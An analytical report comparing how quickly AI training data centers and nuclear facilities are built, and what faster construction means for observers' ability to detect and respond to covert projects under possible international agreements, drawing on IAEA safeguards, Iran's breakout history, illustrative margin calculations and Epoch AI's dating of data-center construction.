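# Construction speed and detection windows: AI data centers compared with nuclear facilities

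## The question and the terms it needs

At the start of September 2024 xAI, Elon Musk's artificial intelligence company, brought a computing cluster called Colossus online in Memphis, Tennessee. It held 100,000 specialized chips and took 122 days to build, according to xAI's web page *Our gigafactory of compute*. Nuclear plants take years to build. Three power reactors joined the grid in 2025, and the World Nuclear Association's *Global highlights for 2025* (2026) lists construction times from 62 months, for a reactor in China, to 163 months, for one in India.

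Outsiders have sometimes found nuclear plants that a government was hiding during the years it took to build them. Researchers now discuss international agreements that would limit the training of the most powerful AI systems, and enforcing one would require finding large data centers. If a company or a government can fit out a data center in a few months, outsiders may have too little time to notice it, work out what it is for and respond.

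### Two routes to bomb material

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* (2009) calls the shortage of weapon-usable material the main constraint on building a nuclear weapon. Fissile material is material whose atoms can split and sustain a chain reaction. The two most important kinds are uranium-235 and plutonium-239, and each needs its own type of plant.

Natural uranium contains only about 0.7 percent uranium-235. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is chemically identical but slightly heavier, so a plant has to sort the atoms by mass, a process called enrichment. Plants usually do this with gas centrifuges. *Nuclear Weapons 101*, an introduction from Columbia University's K=1 Project, explains that the operator turns the uranium into a gas and spins it very fast, so the heavier atoms drift towards the wall and the lighter ones stay nearer the middle. One pass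 separates very little, so an enrichment hall holds thousands of centrifuges, each passing its product on to the next.

Fuel for an ordinary reactor is about 3.5 to 5 percent uranium-235, and uranium at 20 percent or more is considered highly enriched. Any highly enriched uranium can be used in a weapon, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Do Countries Create Nuclear Weapons* explains, but bomb makers usually enrich to 90 percent or more because they then need less uranium and can make the warhead smaller. The Union of Concerned Scientists warns that operators can reconfigure a commercial fuel plant to produce uranium for weapons, so inspectors who identify an enrichment hall can't tell from that alone whether its owner wants it for fuel or for weapons.

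Plutonium barely exists in nature, so it has to be made in a reactor, where neutrons turn some of the uranium in the fuel into plutonium. Workers then use chemical solvents in a reprocessing plant to extract the plutonium from the used fuel. Separating two different elements is easier than separating two forms of the same one, but the used fuel is so radioactive that the plant needs heavy shielding and remote-handling equipment. A state starting from nothing on this route has to build both a reactor and a reprocessing plant, and hide both if it wants secrecy.

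A reactor for making plutonium can be much smaller than a commercial power reactor. The North Korean reactor at Yongbyon, one of the Union's examples of a design well suited to making plutonium, has an electrical capacity of 5 megawatts. Most power reactors begun in the past decade exceed 1,000 megawatts, by the World Nuclear Association's count. The 62 and 163 months above come from commercial power reactors, so they are a poor guide to how long a small military reactor or a centrifuge hall takes to build.

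The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites around the world, defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of nuclear material for which it cannot exclude the possibility of a bomb. Its 2022 safeguards glossary sets this at 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, explains that these figures are not the minimum a bomb needs, though people often read them that way, and points out that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium. Using the lower figure halves the time a given reactor takes to make enough plutonium.

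### What an AI data center consists of

A data center is a building full of computers and the equipment that powers and cools them. Most store files and run websites. This report is about the ones that train AI models. Training means running enormous amounts of data through a model and repeatedly adjusting the numbers inside it until it performs well.

That work runs on chips that can do many calculations at once. Colossus began with the H100, made by the American company Nvidia. The chips need a fast network because thousands of them work on one model and keep exchanging results. NVIDIA (2024) says that its network equipment kept data moving at 95 percent of capacity in Colossus, where standard equipment would have reached 60 percent. These are the seller's own figures, but they illustrate why chips need a fast network to form a training cluster.

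*Elon Musk's just fired up Colossus* (Hetzner, 2024) reports the Memphis utility's estimates that Colossus would need up to 150 megawatts of electricity and up to a million gallons of water a day for cooling. Dividing the electricity by 100,000 chips gives 1.5 kilowatts per H100, including its share of the cooling and everything else on the site. *xAI's Colossus 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025) reports that a year later the site had grown to roughly 230,000 chips, some of them newer models, and about 300 megawatts. That is 1.3 kilowatts per chip, reasonably close to the earlier figure. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, a site with 10,000 H100s would draw about 15 megawatts, and a gigawatt (1,000 megawatts, the output of one large power reactor) would run about 670,000 of them. Several AI companies had gigawatt sites under construction in September 2025.

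IT power is the electricity capacity for the computers alone, while facility power also covers cooling and electrical losses, so the same site can have two correct megawatt figures. Because chips differ in speed, analysts often convert chip counts to H100-equivalents, so a chip that does twice the work of an H100 counts as two.

An AI data center can go into a fairly ordinary building. Colossus, for example, occupies a former Electrolux appliance factory, according to Data Center Frontier's *The Colossus Supercomputer*. But *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a survey of ways to check compliance with rules on large-scale AI, points out that data centers use many specialized components besides the chips, so suppliers' records could expose a hidden data center.

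### Why anyone watches facilities

Nuclear inspection depends on the premise that a bomb requires fissile material, which only a few kinds of plant can produce. Inspectors can therefore monitor those plants rather than the world's physicists and machine shops.

Proposals for AI agreements borrow this reasoning. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) starts from the view of a growing number of experts that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. Governments that shared this view might agree to limits, such as a cap on the computation used to train any one model. Some would also see an advantage in cheating, so each would want a way to check on the others. Training a very large model takes many thousands of chips, which have to be housed somewhere. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) gives a back-of-the-envelope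 estimate that inspecting cutting-edge AI chips would cost about as much as the IAEA's work, or less. The paper also suggests that governments could keep the number of sites manageable by limiting how many they authorize. The estimate predates the current construction of gigawatt-scale data centers, which may have made inspection a bigger task.

All this only works for sites that the inspectors know about. Under the IAEA's rules, a state should report a new nuclear facility as soon as it decides to build it, so a state that complies reports before construction starts. An undeclared facility is one that its owner has not reported even though an agreement requires it. As an example of activity that inspectors missed, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit, cites enrichment work that Iranian dissidents revealed in August 2002 and that traditional safeguards had not detected. No such treaty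 exists yet for AI, so an owner who does not report a data center breaks no duty to declare it. The parallel term is "covert data center", which is one whose owner tries to hide its existence or purpose.

### The detection window

The detection window is the time between the first outward sign of a project and the moment when it is too late to stop its result. The first sign might be cleared ground or an application for a very large power connection. The window ends when the owner has a result that can be moved, because closing the site no longer stops it. The owner of a nuclear plant can carry off the material once there is enough for a bomb, and the owner of a finished AI model can copy its weights, the file of numbers that makes up the model, to another building.

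Within the window, observers must notice a site, interpret it, and respond. A satellite photograph taken in the site's first month doesn't count as noticing if it sits unexamined in an archive for two years. Interpreting the site means establishing that the large shed with its own substation is a training cluster and not a warehouse or a cloud provider's ordinary server farm. Depending on their means, observers might then demand an inspection, impose sanctions, sabotage the site, or attack it.

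Two stretches of time make up most of the window. Build time runs from the first visible site work to first operation. Production time runs from first operation to the dangerous output, which is either enough material for one bomb or a finished training run. Put roughly:

notice + interpret + respond ≤ build time + production time − any time before the first outward sign

As a hypothetical example, suppose observers need two months to notice a site, three to interpret what they see and six to respond, for a total of 11 months. If a nuclear facility takes 60 months to build and 12 to produce its material, they finish about five years before it does. If a data center takes four months to build and three to train a model, they finish four months too late. Cutting their response time from six months to one would let them finish with a month to spare. The ratio between the two construction times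 therefore doesn't determine by itself whether observers can respond in time.

Production time is also much vaguer for AI, because nobody has a figure for computation equivalent to the IAEA's figure for what counts as enough plutonium. Scher and Thiergart call the size of a training run only "sometimes a proxy for risk", and they expect better algorithms and new ways of spreading the work to make verification harder.

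The official term closest to "detection window" is the IAEA's "detection time", a narrower term for the estimated time available to detect a step toward one significant quantity. The agency plans its inspections around "conversion time", the time a state needs to turn the material it has into metal bomb parts. The agency assumes that all the necessary plants already exist and that the other parts of the bomb are ready. On those assumptions, a state that already holds plutonium metal needs seven to ten days. Conversion time therefore excludes construction time, as do the timeliness goals derived from it, which are the longest times the agency allows itself for detecting a diversion.

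A build time means little unless its start and end points are stated. Colossus took 122 days by xAI's count, 19 days counted from the arrival of the first rack of computers, as NVIDIA also reports, and 276 days counted from groundbreaking to the expansion to 200,000 chips. These figures are compatible because they cover different periods. The 19-day figure is nearly useless for measuring warning time, since a site needs its building and most of its power and cooling before the racks can run. Sources also disagree about the starting date. xAI puts groundbreaking in May 2024, while Hetzner writes that the company chose the site only in June.

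Rosatom's *Nuclear Plants Improve Performance*, from the Russian state nuclear company's newsletter, measures reactor construction from the first pouring of concrete to grid connection and gives an average of 114 months for the reactors connected in 2024. This measure leaves out the earlier excavation, which a satellite could see, and ends with a grid connection that a reactor built only for plutonium doesn't need. A single outlier can also distort the average. *Nuclear power's quarter-century of stagnation has no end in sight* (Green 2026), an anti-nuclear campaigner's summary of the annual World Nuclear Industry Status Report, gives a mean of 10.9 years for the 16 reactors connected between 2023 and 2025, or 9.1 years if one outlier is excluded.

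### Three possible answers

One possible answer is that faster construction closes the detection window. Builders have sped up, but it is not obvious that analysts and governments have. Analysts still have to find the site among thousands of legitimate ones, and governments still have to agree on what it is and how to respond. xAI says that others told it to expect construction to take 24 months and that it needed four. If a covert builder could do the same, twenty months of possible warning would disappear. The argument depends on how long it takes to find a site, agree on what it is and agree on a response, and on whether a covert builder can work as fast as an open one.

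Another assumption is that large sites remain visible long enough to be detected. A cluster that draws 150 megawatts gives off about that much heat for as long as it runs, so observers who miss its construction could still detect it during training. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes infrared imaging as particularly promising because it could reveal a large computing site hidden from ordinary view, and lists electricity use and customs data on key components as further clues. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* is slightly more cautious, suggesting that satellite and aerial images could help, especially when combined with inspections of suspect sites. Both papers describe methods that should work, which is weaker evidence than a trial in which one team hid a data center and another found it. The assumption also depends heavily on what counts as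 "large".

Construction time may also be the wrong measure. Breakout means turning an existing, known facility to a forbidden use. The owner of an enrichment plant can reconfigure it to make weapons uranium, and the owner of a data center can start a forbidden training run on machines that have been serving customers for a year. In either case, the detection window includes only production time. Distributed training, in which many separate sites train one model, is a further complication for AI. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a site with 5,000 chips that could take part, which would draw only 7.5 megawatts at 1.5 kilowatts a chip. They conclude that inspectors would do better to track chips from the factory onwards than to rely on detecting secret data centers. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, whistleblowers and chip custody records should also remain useful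 even if a developer splits the work among fairly small clusters.

More than one of these answers could be right for different sites, because detecting a gigawatt campus in open country is a very different problem from detecting 5,000 chips in the back half of an office park.

No published study seems to compare the construction times of nuclear facilities and AI data centers and work out how much the difference reduces warning time. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* compares the two fields, but on matters such as the cost of inspections. An answer has to be pieced together from construction records, histories of particular sites and of who found them when, tests and estimates of detection, and analyses of how quickly states could act.

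## Warning time in theory

Nuclear inspectors have quantified warning time for decades, mostly for cases where a state takes material from a plant they already visit. They start from the significant quantity, which the IAEA sets separately for plutonium, highly enriched uranium and low-enriched uranium. For low-enriched uranium, which a state would still have to enrich further, it is 75 kilograms of uranium-235. The conversion time depends on the material's form.

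The 2001 edition of the IAEA glossary lists the conversion times and the timeliness goals that follow from them:

| Material | Time to make metal bomb parts | Timeliness goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials as oxides or other unirradiated compounds | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials inside used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
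| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

Each goal is at least as long as the slowest conversion in its row. Inspectors who barely met the goal for plutonium metal could discover the loss about three weeks after the state finished the parts. The state would still have to assemble the bomb, but the goals leave no time to respond.

The agency may accept longer goals for a state if it has concluded that the state has no undeclared materials or activities. The official scheme accounts for construction time only indirectly, through this allowance, because a state without a hidden conversion plant would first have to build one.

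### Timely warning

In *Spreading the Bomb without Quite Breaking the Rules* (1976), the American nuclear strategist Albert Wohlstetter argued that many countries could soon come within hours of a bomb without violating any agreement, because the rules let them hold separated plutonium as reactor fuel. By his estimate, a state without nuclear weapons could legally be closer to exploding a plutonium bomb in 1976 than the United States was in the spring of 1947. He thought inspectors were wrong to watch for diversion, because such a country would not need to divert anything until the very end. He wanted to detect a government's approach to the bomb "in time for other governments to do something about it".

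Wohlstetter's cost figures vary greatly with the form of the material. Turning stored plutonium oxide into metal would take no more than a week, in a 3,600-square-foot facility costing about $1.4 million. Extracting plutonium from used fuel required a reprocessing plant that might cost $75 million to $100 million. A state that had only used fuel, rather than separated plutonium, therefore had a large construction project ahead of it, which outsiders might see.

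He didn't think that every country able to build a bomb would do so. Earlier forecasts of rapid spread had failed, he wrote, because the forecasters had looked at technical competence and neglected political will. He worried that once a country had little work left to do, a smaller political shock would be enough to make it build one. The owner of a large data center is in a similar position, having already acquired the chips and power legally.

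Congress put timely warning into law in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978, which covers, among other things, American consent to other countries' reprocessing of fuel that the United States supplied. Under the test described in *U.S. Law, Advance Consents for Reprocessing and the “Timely Warning” Standard* (Greenberg, 2019), the Secretary of Energy must judge that consent won't significantly increase the risk of proliferation, giving "foremost consideration" to whether the United States would learn of a diversion well before the state could make a bomb. This standard is stricter than that of the IAEA, which only aims to detect a diversion before the conversion time is up.

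People then argued about whether warning was a technical matter. Leonard Weiss, who worked for Senator John Glenn, one of the Act's main sponsors, concluded that it was "essentially" technical. But when the Reagan administration proposed long-term consent for Japan in 1987, it counted political and trade indicators alongside Japan's technical capabilities. Greenberg objects that the Act already requires the Secretary to weigh the general risk of proliferation, so a warning test that included the same political factors would be redundant.

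Congress's auditors were less consistent. GAO's *B-219816* (1988), on agreements with Sweden, found the administration's reading legally permissible. A month later, according to Greenberg, GAO concluded that the Japanese agreement did not meet the standard, partly because nobody could guarantee conversion times and political relations thirty years ahead. A Senate resolution to block the Japanese agreement failed 53 to 30.

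Weiss's reading seems more useful here because it lets anyone calculate the warning time for a given site by subtraction. The looser reading lets a trusted owner pass even with no time to spare. That may be sensible diplomacy, but it is little help in judging whether observers could stop that owner if its intentions changed.

### When an owner has to declare a new site

A declaration rule can start the detection window before there is anything to photograph. The IAEA's rule is Code 3.1 of the detailed arrangements that accompany each state's safeguards agreement. *Iran Violated International Obligations on Qom Facility* (Acton 2009) explains that the original version normally required a state to report a new facility at least 180 days before nuclear material first arrived. That left the agency too little time to prepare, so in the early 1990s it modified the rule to require a report as soon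 as a state decides to build. For a plant that takes 36 months to build, the change increases the required notice from about six months to at least 36.

Iran accepted the modified code in February 2003 and announced in March 2007 that it would return to the old one. The IAEA replied that a state can't change these arrangements on its own, and IAEA (2025) records that its board still calls the modified code a legal obligation for Iran. The dispute became urgent in September 2009, when Iran reported that it had already begun building an enrichment plant at Fordow, near Qom.

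For very fast construction, the older 180-day rule could give more warning. Suppose a data center takes four months to build, and the owner reports the project on the day of the decision and starts work the next day. That report gives four months' notice. The 180-day rule would require six months' notice, so the owner would have to report two months before starting work. An AI agreement could sensibly require both a report at the decision and a minimum wait before operation.

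Declaring a site can complete the "notice" step but leave the "interpret" step undone. Iran declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan on June 12, 2025, and inspectors planned to visit on June 13, but Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites that day, and the United States joined in on June 22. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that 17 months later the IAEA still didn't know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material.

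### The margin in months

The inequality in the previous section can be rearranged to give the time that observers have to spare:

margin = build time + production time − (notice + interpret + respond)

This version assumes that the first outward sign appears on the first day of work. In this example, observers need one month to notice a site, two to interpret it and five to respond, for a total of eight months. The table applies that total to three invented projects. All its figures are illustrative and given in months.

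| | Nuclear hall | Two-year campus | Four-month retrofit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Build time | 36 | 24 | 4 |
| Production time | 12 | 3 | 3 |
| Notice, interpret and respond | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Margin | 40 | 19 | −1 |

A one-month change in any of these terms changes the margin by one month, so the term that varies most matters most. The margin is 41 months shorter for the retrofit than for the nuclear hall, and build time accounts for 32 of those months. The two data centers differ only in build time. On these numbers, an ordinary two-year campus leaves plenty of warning, and the problem is limited to projects that start with an existing building and finish in a few months.

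Observers don't control how fast someone else builds, though. Response time is the largest term they do control. Noticing the retrofit instantly would only bring the margin up to zero, while cutting the response from five months to three would leave a month to spare. Governments could do some of the response work in advance, such as agreeing on what happens when an owner refuses an inspection.

### The chance of staying unseen

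A fixed notice time is the least realistic part of that sum, since observers may find one site in a week and miss another altogether. A simple alternative is to assume a constant detection rate, λ, the average number of times a year that observers would discover a site of this kind. The chance that a project stays unseen throughout a build time of B years is then

e^(−λB)

At a discovery rate of λ = 0.5 per year, discovery takes two years on average. A three-year build has a 22 percent chance of being completed undiscovered, a two-year build 37 percent and a four-month build 85 percent. For the four-month build to be as likely to be discovered as the three-year one, its discovery rate would have to be nine times as high, or 4.5 per year.

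Fast construction could itself produce that higher rate, because it puts more workers, lorries and equipment orders into each month. If every delivery carries the same small risk of discovery, and the fast project needs as many deliveries as the slow one, the rate rises exactly ninefold and speed gives no protection from being noticed. Other risks depend on how long construction takes. A satellite that photographs a site once a month gets four chances to spot the fast project instead of 36, however busy the site is.

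The true multiplier for equal amounts of work probably lies between one and nine. If it were three, a midpoint used only for illustration, the four-month project would have a 61 percent chance of staying unseen. A retrofit should be harder to detect than a new campus built at the same pace, because it skips the earthworks and the shell, which are among the easiest things to see from above. A very large new power connection would make the retrofit easier to detect.

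Observers must notice a project early enough to interpret the evidence and respond before it is finished. In the retrofit example, interpretation and response take seven months, which is as long as the whole project. Observers would have to notice it on the first day, and no realistic detection rate makes that likely. If the response took three months instead of five, they would have until the end of the second month, and their chance of noticing it by then would be 8 percent at λ = 0.5 and 53 percent at λ = 4.5. For the nuclear hall, with the original five-month response, the deadline falls in month 41. The chance of noticing the hall in time is 82 percent even at the lower rate, if that rate continues once the hall is running.

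So better detection helps against a fast builder only if the response is also quick. The constant rate of discovery is a simplification, because discoveries often depend on a single informant or document, and a government already under suspicion will get far more attention than one that isn't.

### Breakout from an existing site

The formula can account for the objection that construction time is the wrong measure. In a breakout, the build time is zero, so the margin is production time minus the time observers need.

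Iran shows how short production time can become. At a known enrichment plant, production time depends on the plant's enrichment capacity and on the amount and enrichment level of the uranium the state has ready to feed in, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) traces U.S. estimates of the time Iran would have needed to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. A State Department official put it at as little as one week in March 2022, and the Defense Intelligence Agency put it at "probably less than one week" in May 2025, so observers who needed eight months would have been more than seven months late.

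Returning to the limits of the 2015 nuclear deal would have lengthened Iran's breakout time, but officials expected it to stay under a year because Iran had learned to run more advanced centrifuges. That experience is harder to remove through an agreement than machines and material are.

News reports often confuse breakout time with the time needed to build a weapon. JNS's *Iran still 9-12 months from acquiring nuclear weapon* (2026) cites a Reuters report that American intelligence put the time to a bomb at three to six months before the strikes of June 2025 and nine to twelve months afterwards. These estimates are longer than breakout estimates partly because they include building the weapon. A state could already have moved its uranium elsewhere by the time the weapon is finished, so the breakout estimate is closer to the detection window as defined here.

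Iran's uranium stockpile explains much of its short breakout time. Scientific American reports an IAEA estimate that in June 2025 Iran had 441 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for ten weapons after weeks of further enrichment. Eric Brewer, a former American intelligence analyst, told the Miami Herald that, as far as anyone knew, Iran still had all of its nuclear material, probably deep underground.

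The strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants, which slowed production, but the IAEA also withdrew its inspectors, according to the Congressional Research Service. Breakout had been relatively easy to detect while inspectors were there. Outsiders now have more time if Iran has to rebuild, but they are less able to tell whether it is rebuilding. The US intelligence chief at the time testified in March 2026 that Iran had not resumed enrichment, according to the service's *Iran's Nuclear Program*.

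More known sites can also mean more breakout capacity. In November 2009, Iran announced that it would build ten more enrichment plants. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Revelation of Fordow+10* argued that the danger would shift from a hidden plant to known ones, where Iran could break out rapidly after expelling inspectors in a crisis. Inspectors would catch any quiet misuse, so Iran would probably have to act openly. Noticing and interpreting the breakout would then take almost no time, and the outcome would depend on whether governments could respond within the production time.

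The owner of a known data center may be able to start a forbidden training run without acting openly, because retasking the site leaves the building, the power lines and much of the heat output unchanged. Without monitoring inside the site, observers could take longer to recognize such a run than to find a new building.

The time that remains is the length of the run, which is the number of calculations required divided by the number the site can do per second. An H100 can do roughly 10^15 calculations per second at a precision commonly used for training, and a large cluster might sustain 40 percent of that. These round figures give the following times for a run of 3 × 10^26 calculations, a size chosen so that 100,000 chips take about three months:

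| Site | Length of run | Margin if observers need 8 months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 H100s | 87 days | about −5 months |
| 670,000 H100s (one gigawatt) | 13 days | about −7.5 months |

Better algorithms shorten the run further. If the calculations needed for a given level of ability halved every year, the three-month run would take about six weeks after one year and three weeks after two, on the same machines. Developers may use these gains to train more capable models, so the longest training runs won't necessarily get shorter. But the time needed to reach a fixed level of ability, such as one forbidden by an agreement, keeps falling. An owner could also start from a legally trained model and carry out only the last stage of training, much as Iran's 60 percent uranium had already been through most of the enrichment work needed for weapons-grade material.

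Limiting the size of each site would give observers more time. With 10,000 H100s, a run of 10^26 calculations takes about nine and a half months, so observers who need eight months would have about a month and a half to spare. This works only if the owner can't link several sites together or add chips from a hidden stock.

The objection is right for owners who already have enough computers, and slower construction would not help there. It is much weaker for a government or company that still has to build data centers. Fast construction also shortens the time until such a builder has enough computers.

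### A model of hiding against finding

The calculations so far hold the observers' abilities constant. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) models what happens when the technologies for hiding and finding a nuclear weapons program both improve. The paper treats AI as a tool that could help a state design and conceal a bomb, so its model covers nuclear programs, not data centers.

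The model's central quantity is the Relative Advantage Index, the score for hiding minus the score for finding. Hiding starts at 20 and finding at 50, so the index starts at −30, well in the detectors' favor. The hiding score follows an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling of 120. The finding score rises in steps, because governments tend to upgrade their methods after a crisis. The model converts the index into a probability of detection, which is nearly 100 percent today, 55 percent when the scores are equal, and never below 10 percent.

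Allison and Herzog run three scenarios. In "Limited AI" the growth rate of the hiding score corresponds to doubling about every three years, in "Disruptive AI" about every two, and in "Transformative AI" every seven months, before the ceiling slows it. Each scenario has a version with ordinary detector upgrades, worth five and four points, and a "moonshot" version with three earlier and larger ones. States attempt a secret program at a rate of 0.05 a year. In a further set of runs that rate can rise up to fourfold once hiding has a large lead, on the theory that more states would then be tempted. The results are the expected number of undetected attempts in ten years:

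| Scenario | Ordinary upgrades | Moonshot | Ordinary, more attempts | Moonshot, more attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Limited AI | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.17 | about 0 |
| Disruptive AI | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Transformative AI | 0.40 | 0.39 | 1.44 | 0.90 |

Allison and Herzog conclude that early investment in detection is worthwhile unless hiding improves extremely fast, in which case they favor controlling the enabling technology or reducing states' desire for a bomb. They also find that when hiding improves quickly, upgrading detection two years earlier helps more than doubling the size of the upgrade.

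Detection goes from nearly certain to very unlikely within a few points of the crossover, where hiding overtakes finding. The values in the first two columns are therefore roughly the number of years left in the decade after the crossover, multiplied by 0.045 (the attempt rate times the 90 percent of attempts that then go undetected). With ordinary upgrades, the crossover comes after about 6.3, 4.4 and 1.1 years. The starting scores, growth rates and ceiling determine those dates. Allison and Herzog chose the scores as plausible values and describe the model as a way to structure thinking, not a forecast.

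The most encouraging result, the zero for Limited AI with the moonshot, depends heavily on the ten-year horizon. The detectors' score ends at 82, while the hiding score is still rising towards 120 and, by the published equation, would pass 82 about four months after the decade ends.

One of the reported sensitivity tests also looks wrong. Allison and Herzog write that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10 to 15 percent halves the expected number of undetected attempts in the fastest scenarios. In their equation, that change reduces the share of attempts that escape detection from 90 to 85 percent of what it would be without a minimum, so the expected number falls by only about 6 percent.

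The evidence for the attempt rate is also thin. The 0.05 figure rests partly on a count of secret programs discovered since 1991, which leaves out any that stayed hidden. The rate matters because letting it rise increases the Transformative AI result from 0.40 to 1.44.

The model omits both build time and response time, which is its largest gap for studying construction speed. In the model, a program that takes three years has the same chance of detection as one that takes four months, and a discovery on the last day counts as much as one on the first.

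## How long nuclear plants and AI data centers take to build

Real construction times vary far more than the invented examples of a 36-month enrichment hall and a four-month data center suggest. The United States built its first large plutonium reactor in about a year during the Second World War, while a Slovak power reactor begun in 1985 was still unfinished at the start of 2026. xAI converted an old factory into an AI data center in about four months, but the slowest gigawatt data center campus was on course to take more than three years.

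### Power reactors

Recent average construction times for power reactors range from about nine to eleven years. Visualizing Energy's *Global nuclear reactor construction starts and duration, 1949-2023* gives 9.4 years for 2013 to 2022, close to the 114 months (9.5 years) that Rosatom reports for reactors connected in 2024. Construction used to be faster. Sustainability by Numbers' *How long does it take to build a nuclear reactor?* gives an average of 6 to 8 years from the first concrete, based on IAEA data going back to the 1950s, and some reactors took less than five.

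*The World Nuclear Industry Status Report 2025* (Schneider, Hazemann and colleagues, 2025) counted 63 reactors under construction in July 2025, on which work had started an average of 5.3 years earlier. This average covers only the time elapsed so far, and many of the reactors were far from finished. It had been 5.9 years in mid-2024 and probably fell because China had started several new reactors.

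Reactor projects routinely run late. In at least six of the 11 countries building reactors, every project was behind schedule. Of the 14 reactors that the industry had expected to start up in 2024, seven did. It expected 13 startups in 2025, but Schneider and colleagues count four and the World Nuclear Association lists three. The French reactor at Flamanville started up in December 2024, 12 years late and at six times its original cost estimate.

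Much of the time it takes to build a nuclear plant goes to licensing and delays rather than construction work. According to Visualizing Energy, licensing in the United States grew longer as builders had to complete environmental studies, consult the public and negotiate with several regulators. Protests have also delayed plants. In Bangladesh, sanctions on Russia reportedly delayed equipment for two Russian-designed reactors, and workers at the local construction company went on strike in spring 2025. China builds faster, which the World Nuclear Association links to building standardized designs one after another.

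The longest construction times also include years when nobody was working. Builders started Iran's second Bushehr reactor in 1976, stopped for 40 years and resumed in 2019. Start-up is now planned for 2029. According to the World Nuclear Association, only one of the reactors that have been under construction for more than ten years, a prototype in India, has had continuous work for that long. Observers can still notice an idle site, so those years belong in the detection window, but they are weak evidence of how fast a determined builder could go.

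A secret military reactor would face no public hearings, so commercial averages probably overstate how much warning such a project would give.

### Enrichment and reprocessing plants

The world has far fewer enrichment and reprocessing plants than reactors, so their average construction times are not very informative. The European company Urenco began building a commercial enrichment plant in New Mexico in 2006 and started enriching uranium there in 2010, then kept adding centrifuges for years. Reprocessing plants can take much longer to build. Japan Nuclear Fuel began building its commercial plant at Rokkasho in 1993 and still had not opened it thirty years later.

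Both are commercial plants, and a state that wants a few weapons needs only a small fraction of the capacity of either. Rokkasho is designed to process 800 tonnes of used fuel a year, which would yield roughly 8 tonnes of plutonium, or a thousand significant quantities. The enrichment work that goes into one year's fuel for a large power reactor could instead produce enough highly enriched uranium for around twenty bombs.

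Making a plant smaller shortens some parts of the job more than others. Centrifuges have to survive extreme speeds, and workers make them in workshops that may be far from the enrichment hall. If a state makes its centrifuges first and builds the hall last, the visible build time covers only the end of the project. Once used fuel has contaminated the shielded cells of a reprocessing plant, workers can't walk in to fix a leaking pipe, so a careful operator tests everything beforehand. A military operator who accepted more accidents and needed the plant for only a few months could skip much of that testing.

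Most evidence on weapons-scale plants comes from sites that states tried to hide, such as Natanz and Fordow in Iran. Their builders did not publish schedules, so outsiders have had to reconstruct the dates.

### Two fast nuclear cases

The B Reactor at Hanford, in Washington State, produced plutonium for the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb program. The chemical company DuPont began building it in 1943 and started it up in September 1944. Accounts of the construction time range from 11 to about 15 months, depending on which early work they include. Hanford's first plutonium reached the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos in February 1945.

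DuPont had priority for scarce materials, needed no regulator's permission and employed about 45,000 people across the Hanford site at its peak, although it had only much smaller reactors to learn from. A state today could start with far more published knowledge, but a workforce of that size would be very hard to hide from satellites. Hanford shows how fast a government can build a large reactor when it spares no expense, not how fast it could build one in secret.

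The other case is a hypothetical plant. In August 1977, a memorandum from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government research center, outlined a simple reprocessing plant that a country could use to extract plutonium from the used fuel of its power reactors. By its estimate, a country could build the plant and start running it in four to six months. A year earlier, Wohlstetter had put the price of a reprocessing plant at up to $100 million, which suggested a much bigger project.

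GAO's *Quick and Secret Construction of Plutonium Reprocessing Plants* (1978) reviewed the claim for Congress. The auditors found wide disagreement about how quickly anyone could build such a plant. They concluded that building one in four to six months was "not highly probable" but credible under some circumstances. They were more confident that many countries in no hurry had the necessary technical ability or could acquire it.

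The agencies involved told GAO that building and running the plant would carry a substantial risk of detection. GAO had only limited access to information about this risk, and it noted limits on what detection methods could cover. The review is therefore much better evidence on construction speed than on the chance of detection.

GAO also concluded that the possibility of a quick secret plant should not weigh heavily in decisions about allowing reprocessing, because American policy was mainly concerned with the spread of legitimate plants. But it saw the memorandum as a reminder of the need to deter countries from diverting used fuel.

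No publicly known plant follows the Oak Ridge design, so the estimate is untested. It assumes that the country already has used fuel, as any country with an established nuclear power industry does.

### How Epoch AI dates a data center

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, publishes the most detailed public construction records for AI data centers. It compiles them from satellite images, permits and company statements. Construction time starts when land clearing or other construction becomes visible or appears in local permits. Low-resolution images are available about every three days, but clouds can hide a site, and sharper images are available only irregularly.

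First operation is the first sign that a site is drawing power or running. To identify it, Epoch looks for official documents, or for images of a finished building with power and cooling equipment in place. By default, Epoch assumes that first operation comes 150 days after the roof is complete, which allows time to fit out the interior, install the racks and connect the network. If the power or cooling equipment is still missing by then, Epoch postpones the date until it has evidence of both.

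The final milestone is the earliest date on which the whole site has at least one gigawatt of facility power. The campus may still be growing then. Because permits and images arrive at intervals, a site may already be well past one gigawatt when Epoch records the milestone.

The 150-day assumption is reasonable for typical sites but poorly suited to detecting an unusually fast one. If a company needed only 60 days after finishing the roof, the assumption would date first operation three months too late. Epoch adjusts the assumption for particular sites. It added four months to the usual five for two buildings at New Carlisle, Indiana, because their cooling equipment was unfinished. For a planned campus in Texas, it adds six months to the construction completion dates in state filings.

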